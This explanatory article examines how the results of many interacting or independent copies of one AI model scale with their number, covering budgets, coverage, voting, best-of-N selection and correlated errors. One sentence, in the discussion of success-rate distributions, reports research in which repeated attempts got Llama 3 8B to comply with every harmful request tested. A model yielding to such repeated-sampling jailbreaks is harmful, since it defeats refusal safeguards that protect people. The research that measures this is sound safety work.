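# How the output of interacting AI instances scales with their number

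## What does it mean for output to scale with the number of AI instances?

The question became pressing in 2026, when developers began running hundreds or thousands of copies of one AI model on a single task. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 copies settled a long-open problem in mathematics. Adding a copy takes more computing power but no new training, so a developer can run as many as its hardware supports. It is harder to establish how much each additional copy contributes. Ten copies may finish a job in a tenth of the time, or in half the time, or they may all make the same mistake. The answer also depends on the resources each copy receives and on what the experimenter counts as output, and published figures often differ on both.

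### Models, instances and agents

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that the weights stay the same while the model is in use, so it learns nothing further. A developer can keep the weights in one file and load it on any number of machines.

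An instance is one running session of a model. Each instance has its own context, which is the text the model takes into account: the instructions, the user's messages, and whatever the instance has read or written so far. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. In the philosophical debate over what counts as a single AI individual, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model, an abstract function with a given architecture and weights, from the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Here, "instance" means the virtual instance, and instances with the same weights are copies of one another.

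An agent is an instance that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as web search or a program that executes code. Conventional software runs in a loop around the model, passing the model's requests to the tools, adding the results to the context and calling the model again. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* stresses that developers can adjust this software a line at a time, while even a minor update of the model's weights is a big project. A swarm is a large group of agents, usually copies, that work on one goal.

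Copies with identical weights can behave differently through chance alone. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 70% to one continuation of an argument and 30% to another, two copies with the same context will diverge 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Each token drawn becomes part of the context, so a small early difference can grow.

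Instructions matter too. In one experiment, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told some swarms only to form teams and work together, and told others which types of team to form. History has a similar effect, because an agent that has spent three hours on a failed approach has that work in its context and a fresh copy does not. Tools also have this effect if one agent can run code and another can only read. All of these change what goes into the model and what the software draws from it. They don't change the weights, so ten copies that start from the same context also start from the same 70-to-30 odds.

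### Full budgets, shared budgets and deadlines

In a hypothetical case, one agent needs 12 hours for a job, and ten agents that divide the work need 2 hours. Anyone comparing the single agent with the ten has to decide how long each may work, and there are three common ways to do so.

| What the experimenter fixes | The single agent gets | The ten agents get | Who finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours for every agent | 12 agent-hours | up to 120 agent-hours | both |
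| 12 agent-hours in total | 12 agent-hours | 1.2 hours each | the single agent only |
| a deadline of 2 hours | 2 agent-hours | 20 agent-hours | the ten only |

The same ten agents come out level, worse or better, although nothing about them has changed.

If every agent gets a full budget, total spending rises with the number of agents, so the experiment measures the effect of spending more. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) notes that one more separate attempt can only raise the best score, so the result can hardly get worse when the agents work independently. A rising curve is therefore close to guaranteed in this set-up, and it doesn't show whether the money would have achieved more if spent another way.

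Dividing a fixed budget among more agents is the stricter test of a group, because a team that outperforms one agent after using ten times the tokens may have done better because of the extra tokens. The budget may consist of tokens, tool calls or anything else that agents use up, and if the shares are equal, each of N agents receives 1/N of it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the choice as one between scaling up, which makes a single agent stronger, and scaling out across many. According to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), studies frequently examine methods in isolation without matching their computing budgets.

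An experiment can also give groups of every size the same deadline. Anthropic did this when it let swarms of different sizes build a computer game for 12 hours, with a separate virtual machine for every agent. Total computing grows with the number of agents, as it does with full budgets, but a small group may have to stop well short of what it could achieve. The design suits a customer who needs an answer by the evening much better than someone who wants to know what the group is capable of. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on generating programs along with proofs of their correctness, plots performance separately against the total number of model calls and against waiting time, so readers can see whether a gain in one came at the expense of the other.

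### What counts as output

Coverage is the share of problems that at least one of N attempts solves. If one attempt at each of 100 problems solves 40 of them, and ten attempts at each solve 60, coverage rises from 40% to 60%. The user benefits only if they can tell which attempts succeeded. This requires a verifier, which is a reliable way to distinguish a correct or better result from a worse one, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

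Many tasks have no single right answer, so the natural measure of output is the best result found, such as the fastest version of a program. This result does not necessarily improve as more work is completed. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulated swarms on tasks of about 700 steps, where a step opens only once the steps it builds on are complete. It scored each run by the share of steps finished (also called coverage, but counting steps within one task) and by the highest value among those steps. About five in six early steps improve on their predecessor, compared with one in three at the deepest level, and the best step is typically 94% of the way down. Agents that spread across the shallow levels can therefore finish many steps before any agent gets near the best one.

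Time to a given result is the simplest measure. The experimenter sets a target and times how long the group takes to reach it. The number of distinct advances is the most awkward measure, because someone has to decide when two results are the same. Counting documents does not solve this problem. In *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reported that nearly 1,000 agents produced 936 research papers in 12 weeks. That is almost one paper per agent, but the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. The number of distinct advances must therefore be lower than 936, but it cannot be worked out from the number of papers.

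In the invented case, the single agent and the ten agents differ on only one of the four measures, time. They solve the same problem, reach the same result and make one advance.

### Speed-up, efficiency and the exponent λ

Going from 12 hours to 2 is a speed-up of 6. Ten agents working without losses would have achieved a speed-up of 10, so the efficiency is 60%. The ten agents use 20 agent-hours against 12 for a single agent, so getting the result ten hours sooner takes two-thirds more labour.

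Economists who study research describe such losses with a parallelization exponent, written λ (lambda). They assume that the rate of progress is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power λ:

rate ∝ N^λ

Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many workers if λ = 1 and four times as many if λ = 0.5. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, says that economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter and that in practice it usually lies between 0 and 1. In the invented case, 10^λ = 6, so λ = log 6 / log 10, or about 0.78. If that value held for larger groups, each further halving of the time would take about 2.4 times as many agents.

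None of these figures measures reach, which is the range of results that can be achieved at all, given ample time. Speed is how soon a given result arrives. The single agent in the example also finishes, but later. To show that a larger group has greater reach, an experimenter would have to let the smaller group, or the single agent, run until it stopped improving, and then find that the larger group had gone further. A comparison that ends early can mislead. Understanding AI describes a chart from the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's technical report on that model, in which 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30 after two hours. The smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

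Adding instances could plausibly increase or reduce reach. A long task can fill the context window of one instance, and a group can spread the material over many contexts. But when several workers each hold part of the problem, no single instance considers the whole, which Dwarkesh's *Questions about the Future of AI*, a podcaster's list of open problems, calls a parallelization penalty. Speed and reach are separate questions for a single task with a fixed target, but the distinction weakens where results build on each other. Understanding AI gives the example of AI research, in which a swarm that completes its experiments sooner does not become more capable, but the next model may.

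### The shapes a curve can take

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical essay on swarms by the futurist Ramez Naam, ranks the possible curves by how quickly output grows with input. On the steepest, doubling the input more than doubles the output. The linear case is second, where output doubles with input, as it may when the jobs are independent. Power laws with an exponent below 1 are third. Doubling the output then takes 2^(1/a) times the input, where a is the exponent, which is 4 times at 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. The logarithmic curve is fourth. Every tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output, so if going from 10 to 100 agents adds five points, adding five more requires 1,000 agents. On the flattest curves, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may level off.

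A single comparison is not enough to distinguish these shapes. In the invented case, the speed is 1 for one agent and 6 for ten, and every curve in the following table passes through both points.

| Curve | Speed-up with 10 agents | With 100 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each further agent adds 0.56 | 6 | 56 | 5,556 |
| Power law: λ = 0.78 | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| Logarithmic: each tenfold increase adds 5 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
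| Plateau: 7.4% of the work allows only one worker at a time | 6 | 12 | 13.5 |

The plateau in the last row arises when part of a job has to be done one step after another, because adding agents cannot shorten that part. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the resulting ceiling as one divided by the serial share, so a share of 7.4% gives a ceiling of 13.5. The plateau and the logarithmic curve are still almost indistinguishable at 100 agents, and a λ calculated from ten agents is of little use for predicting output at ten thousand.

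The shape of a measured curve can vary from task to task. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, 20 independent agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, depending on the task. If the gain over a single agent grew logarithmically, the figure would be 65% (log 20 / log 100). The gains were therefore close to logarithmic on some tasks and had nearly levelled off by 20 agents on others.

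The shape can also depend on the scale used to express the output. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert the odds of winning into a lead in points, with 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds. Suppose one side submits the best of ten independent attempts and the other submits a single attempt. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best (leaving ties aside), so the side with ten wins 10 times out of 11, which means odds of ten to one and a lead of 400 points. With a hundred attempts, the lead is 800 points. For the same attempts, the rating therefore rises logarithmically with their number, while the odds of winning rise in direct proportion to it.

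Finally, output can rise and then fall as agents are added. With a fixed total budget, this should happen at some point, because each agent's share eventually becomes too small for useful work. It can also happen when every agent has a full budget, if the agents have to coordinate. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* points out that a group does worse than a single agent once coordination uses up more than the parallel work saves. How soon that happens depends on which agents have to communicate with each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so if every pair exchanges messages, overhead grows much faster than labour.

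## How much is gained by running copies that never communicate?

Copies that never exchange messages have no coordination overhead. Each one receives the same problem, works on it alone and returns an answer, and conventional software collects the answers. Researchers call this repeated or parallel sampling. The gain depends on how often a single attempt succeeds and on whether anyone can pick out the successes.

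### Coverage on one problem and on many

Suppose that one attempt solves a problem with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one of them succeeds with probability

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent attempt at a problem has a probability p = 0.1 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with fifty. Each further attempt removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure, so the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

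A benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) mixes easy problems with hard ones, and its coverage curve is the average of the curves for the individual problems. Suppose p = 0.1 for half of the problems and p = 0 for the other half. One attempt per problem covers 5%, ten cover about 33%, and fifty cover 49.7%. Coverage never passes 50%, because copies with the same weights and instructions all have the same zero chance on the second half. Putting the average success rate of 5% into the formula would give 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this shortcut always overestimates coverage when success rates differ between problems.

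### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models they used are weak by current standards. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts. The fit was poor on some formal proofs, and the Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

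A power law is surprising if the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that it does, and traced the power law to the mix of difficulties. Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. After N attempts, the copies have solved most problems with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it, so the unsolved share is close to the share of problems with p below about 1/N. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is 1/(N + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. It shrinks more slowly if many problems have a p very close to zero.

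The general result needs one assumption, which is that near p = 0 the density of problems is C × p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. The unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)^N over all problems. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), and substituting z = pN moves N out of the integral:

unsolved share ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

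Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant here. The measured power laws describe the negative logarithm of coverage, which almost equals the unsolved share when coverage is high. A small b means that many problems are nearly impossible. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many at b = 1 and 16 times as many at b = 0.25. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild assumptions a power law can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

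Other distributions of p produce other curves. When researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to comply with harmful requests, every request succeeded within the budget of attempts. No group of nearly impossible requests was left, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the failure rate falls this fast whenever the density of p falls steeply enough towards p = 0. A group of problems with p exactly 0 produces a plateau, as in the invented benchmark.

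At large N, further gains come almost entirely from the hardest problems. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), whether a single attempt at a problem has a 25% or a 75% chance of success makes almost no difference to a forecast, so the paper proposes concentrating test attempts on the hardest problems. A benchmark that ten copies nearly complete is therefore a poor guide to what 10,000 copies could do on harder work.

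### Coverage needs a verifier

On SWE-bench Lite, test suites can identify the working solutions, so a developer can use the gain in coverage. Brown and colleagues had no such tests for MATH, a set of competition problems. When they increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with the automatic answer-selection method that improved most.

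Even a fairly good checker can accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts about 10 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven is correct. A million attempts would leave that ratio unchanged. Real test suites also reject some correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

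More recent evidence comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They tested five inexpensive reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, and in 457 of the 500 cases at least one program was correct. The researchers then compared several ways of choosing among the same programs:

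| Rule for choosing one of the three programs | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The same model reads all three and picks one | 376 |
| The same, but the first available program counts if the model returns no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passes most of the examples printed with the problem | 453 |

Running the examples is an incomplete test, but it recovered nearly all of the coverage and cost less than having the model judge the answers. Much of the model's shortfall came from cases where it chose no answer, which a line of conventional code can fix. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, using the model's choice, or the first available answer if it made none, gave 186 correct submissions from 292 sets of answers. A simple vote gave 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

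### Majority voting

Voting needs no verifier, because the software returns the most common final answer. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this to as many as 40 answers from copies of one model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Llama2-13B rose from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the much larger Llama2-70B scored with a single attempt. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 73% to 85%. On the harder MATH problems, Llama2-13B rose only from 3% to 9%. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) repeated the procedure with up to 25 agents and again found gains in mathematics.

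As votes accumulate, the law of large numbers brings each answer's share of the vote closer to the model's probability of giving that answer, so the model's most common answer wins. The right answer does not need an absolute majority. If it has a probability of 0.4 and no wrong answer is above 0.1, voting becomes almost certain to succeed. If it still has 0.4 but one wrong answer has 0.5, voting becomes almost certain to fail. The following figures are for the second case, with the remaining 0.1 spread thinly over other answers.

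| Attempts | At least one is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 37% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 14% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | below 0.1% |

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports real questions on which a model's most common answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 answered one fact-checking question correctly 34% of the time and gave a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. Across 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000.

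The rise and fall comes from mixing two kinds of question. Suppose there are two possible answers to each question, that p is 0.85 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. A single attempt is right 67% of the time. Five votes raise this to 71%, 101 votes lower it to 61%, and the limit is 60%. The easy questions improve quickly and soon have nothing left to gain. The hard ones are closer to an even split, so they deteriorate slowly and go on doing so after the easy ones have settled. For cases like this one, Chen and colleagues give the best number of votes as

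N* = 2 × log[(α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

where α is the share of easy questions and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on easy and hard ones. Here it comes to about 5.

Bay and Yearick later measured where voting levels off by analysing 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at about 45% after some 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the voting score came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered. A stronger model than this very small one would level off higher, but still at the share of problems on which its most common answer is correct.

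### The best of N

When the goal is the best result and software can score every attempt, the gain depends on how much the attempts vary. If their quality follows a normal distribution, the expected best of N lies this far above the mean, in standard deviations:

| Attempts | Exact scores | Scores that correlate 0.5 with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
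| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less than the one before. If the programs' running times average 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 5, the fastest of ten takes about 92 seconds and the fastest of 10,000 about 81. A better model can help far more than additional copies. If its average is one standard deviation better and the spread is the same, its best result from 100 attempts matches the weaker model's best from more than 2,000.

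The normal distribution also predicts that 20 attempts achieve 74% of the gain from 100. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* measured 60% to 94%, so the assumption is reasonable on average but unreliable for any particular task. The gains end sooner if quality has a firm upper limit and last longer if an occasional attempt is far better than the rest.

The right-hand column in the table shows how much a poor scorer reduces the gain. When scores and quality are both normally distributed, the gain from choosing the top-scoring attempt is proportional to the correlation between the two. In the example, 10,000 attempts with the poor scorer achieve less than 100 with an exact one. Developers often use a reward model, which is trained to score answers. For right-or-wrong tasks, Bay and Yearick place such scorers between a perfect verifier, which would turn all of the coverage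 into output, and a score that only tracks how common an answer is, which does no better than voting. With the reward model that Brown and colleagues tried on mathematics, results stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

### Many attempts or one longer attempt

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can also use it to run a single copy that reasons for longer. Adding copies doesn't change p, the success rate of a short attempt, but a longer attempt may succeed more often. With a perfect verifier, one attempt N times as long is better than N short ones if its success rate exceeds 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.2, at least one of four short attempts succeeds 59% of the time, so the long attempt needs nearly triple the success rate of a short one to match them. If a proof needs more steps than a short attempt can hold, p is zero and only a longer attempt can succeed. Without a verifier, the threshold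 for the long attempt is lower, because the developer may not choose the correct answer even when a short attempt finds it.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for longer attempts because, once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computing. It concludes that further progress requires more computing per answer. But longer reasoning doesn't reliably raise p. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that additional reasoning can lower accuracy on questions that depend on factual knowledge. It also cites work in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, partly because errors accumulate. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which a single chain of reasoning, beyond a certain length, does worse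 than parallel sampling on the same budget.

Their own experiment tests a related method, in which a model criticises its first answer and then revises it. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × r − p × d

A model that corrects 20% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers gains nothing from revision once p, the share of first answers that are right, reaches 0.8. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems with one answer, 48 with revision, and 52 when it wrote three answers and chose among them. Both methods could use up to four times the tokens of one answer, but revision cost $0.096 per problem and choosing among three answers cost $0.176. Two parallel answers cost about as much as revision and solved 47, although a vote between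 only two answers cannot improve on the first. This experiment therefore shows no clear winner at equal cost. Only two of the five models could run revision, and the other one, Qwen3-Next, solved 31 problems with one answer, 30 with revision, and 30 when choosing among three answers.

On 160 tasks that involve operating apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 with a single attempt and 55 when it reviewed its own work every two steps. Parallel attempts are harder to arrange on such tasks because an agent cannot start again after sending a message or deleting a file. Yang and colleagues therefore had the models draft several plans and carry out only one. Flash then completed 82 tasks with two plans and 81 with four. Three of the other four models did worse with several plans than with a single attempt, often because they failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence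 about the value of comparing plans.

A third way to spend the money is on a single attempt by a stronger model. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by a cheap model solved more software issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost, when test suites identified the successes. In the 2026 mathematics test, a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 problems at $0.103 per problem, while choosing one of three answers from Flash solved 52. Flash's three answers cost more than the Opus answer at Flash's peak rate, and slightly less, $0.088 per problem, at half that rate.

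## Why do copies of one model repeat each other?

The coverage formula treats attempts at the same problem as independent. This is correct for copies that never communicate, because the software draws each copy's tokens separately. Copies that take a whole exam still mostly pass and fail the same questions, because all copies have the same chance of success on any given question, and that chance varies from one question to the next.

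### Independent on one question, alike across many

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of success on each question in one half of an exam and a 0.1 chance in the other half. Two copies' results are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once the question is fixed. Across the whole exam, however, they are correlated. Each copy is right on half the questions, and both are right on 41%, the average of 0.9² and 0.1², compared with 25% if their results were unrelated. This is because if the first copy is right, the question probably belongs to the easy half, so the second copy is right 82% of the time.

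The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p again be the chance of success on a given question, and p̄ its average over all questions. Two copies are both right on that question with probability p², so over the whole exam they are both right with a probability equal to the average of p². For unrelated copies the figure would be p̄². The difference between the two is the variance of p. Dividing it by the variance of a single copy's result, which is p̄(1 − p̄) for anything that is either right or wrong, gives the correlation between two copies:

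ρ = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

In the example, Var(p) is 0.16 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25, so ρ = 0.64. If every question had the same p, ρ would be 0. If the model always solved some questions and never solved the others, ρ would be 1 and a second copy would add nothing.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) states that independent sampling has ρ = 0 by construction. Its appendix, however, reports that copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, had a ρ of 0.957 on difficult multiple-choice questions and 0.923 on graduate-level science before exchanging any messages. These values are consistent because ρ is zero on one fixed question, while the appendix measures it across a whole set of questions. At a ρ of 0.957, two copies differ in whether they are right on at most about 2% of the questions, since the share is 2 × p̄(1 − p̄) × (1 − ρ). The experiment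 used a temperature of 0.4, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so ρ would probably be lower with ordinary sampling.

Their data also allow a rough check of the explanation. In one condition, the copies revised their answers after reading text about unrelated questions. Their results on the multiple-choice set had a correlation of 0.79, which fell to 0.04 when Bertalanič and Fortuna corrected for how often the first answers to each question were right. In another condition, each copy reread only its own answer, and the same correction reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.33. Those copies had no contact with each other either, so the remaining correlation probably reflects success rates that changed during revision. The correction is crude, and on the science questions it produced negative values in both conditions.

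### Kish's formula and its ceiling

Survey researchers face a similar problem, since a pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. In 1965, the statistician Leslie Kish published a correction for such samples. The same correction converts N correlated AI agents into an effective number of independent ones.

Take the share of N agents that are right on a question. If each agent's result has variance σ² and the agents are independent, the variance of this share is σ²/N. Correlation adds a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and the variance becomes

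σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The effective number is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| ρ | 10 agents count as | 30 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.64 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

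Even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes almost all of the last 970 agents redundant. The ceiling exists because, as in majority voting, more copies only make it clearer which answer the model favours, whether or not that answer is right. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the levelling-off of votes among identical small-model agents to this kind of correlation.

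### What the effective number leaves out

N_eff measures the precision of a pooled judgement, such as a vote or an average score, not the chance that at least one agent makes a rare find. In the exam with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, 30 copies count as 1.5 agents. If each question has only two possible answers, a majority vote among them is right on nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, so it scores about 50%, the same as a single copy. But at least one of the 30 copies solves a given hard question 96% of the time, which brings coverage to 98%. The extra copies are therefore very useful to someone with a verifier that can pick out the correct answers, even though they add almost nothing to a vote.

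The formula can also be too optimistic. If p is 0.002 on half of a set of research problems and exactly 0 on the rest, the correlation is only 0.001, and 100 copies count as 91 independent ones. Yet no number of copies will solve more than half of the problems. When successes are rare, most pairs of copies fail together whatever the cause, so problems that are impossible for this model barely raise ρ.

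Different answers don't guarantee independent successes either. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave 30 copies of the same Qwen model arithmetic problems with free-form answers and let each copy revise its own work. The final answers were about as varied as a set of six equally common answers. But many of the different answers were different mistakes, so the correlation between the copies' successes was still 0.69, which makes the 30 copies equivalent to 1.4 independent agents.

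### Measurements of shared errors

Most of the published measurements compare different models, which should set a lower limit on the similarity of copies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

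| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 12.7% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the effect somewhat, because test writers include plausible wrong options that unrelated test-takers would also tend to choose. The leaderboards also contain closely related models. Two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But shared ancestry can't explain every case. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

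Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree more by chance. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than such a pair. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for company, architecture and size. Errors in the answer keys could account for part of it, since accurate models would all give the true answer to a mislabelled question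 and all be marked wrong.

Panels of AI judges, which are models that evaluate text, provide the most direct estimates of N_eff. Developers combine several judges in the hope that their errors cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models with public weights on 1,133 pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts.

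| Study | Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli's effective number for human annotators on the same items is 5.8. On two related datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

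Nine copies of a single judge would have done worse on this measure than the mixed panel. Kohli ran the judges at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, so copies with the same prompt would have given almost identical answers and counted as barely more than one judge. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. These figures come from tasks where a judge picks from a few labels, and they don't carry over directly to long research tasks, where an agent makes thousands of choices.

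### Sameness in open-ended answers

A request for a slogan or a research idea has no single right answer, so researchers have to compare the answers with each other. They usually use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers. The similarity of two texts is close to 1 if their lists point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare models' answers to 100 real user requests, with 50 answers per model for each request. The average similarity among a model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

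Part of that contrast arises because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by taking answers from 43 of the original models and pairing those that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some of the sameness is therefore real, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

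Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 85% of those with only one metaphor. The single-metaphor answers were about as varied as an even split among 1.9 metaphors. Answers about time were unusually uniform, though. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

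Neither study compared the models' answers with people's. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, so a model that makes that comparison most of the time may be reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small number of crowdsourced answers but discarded them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

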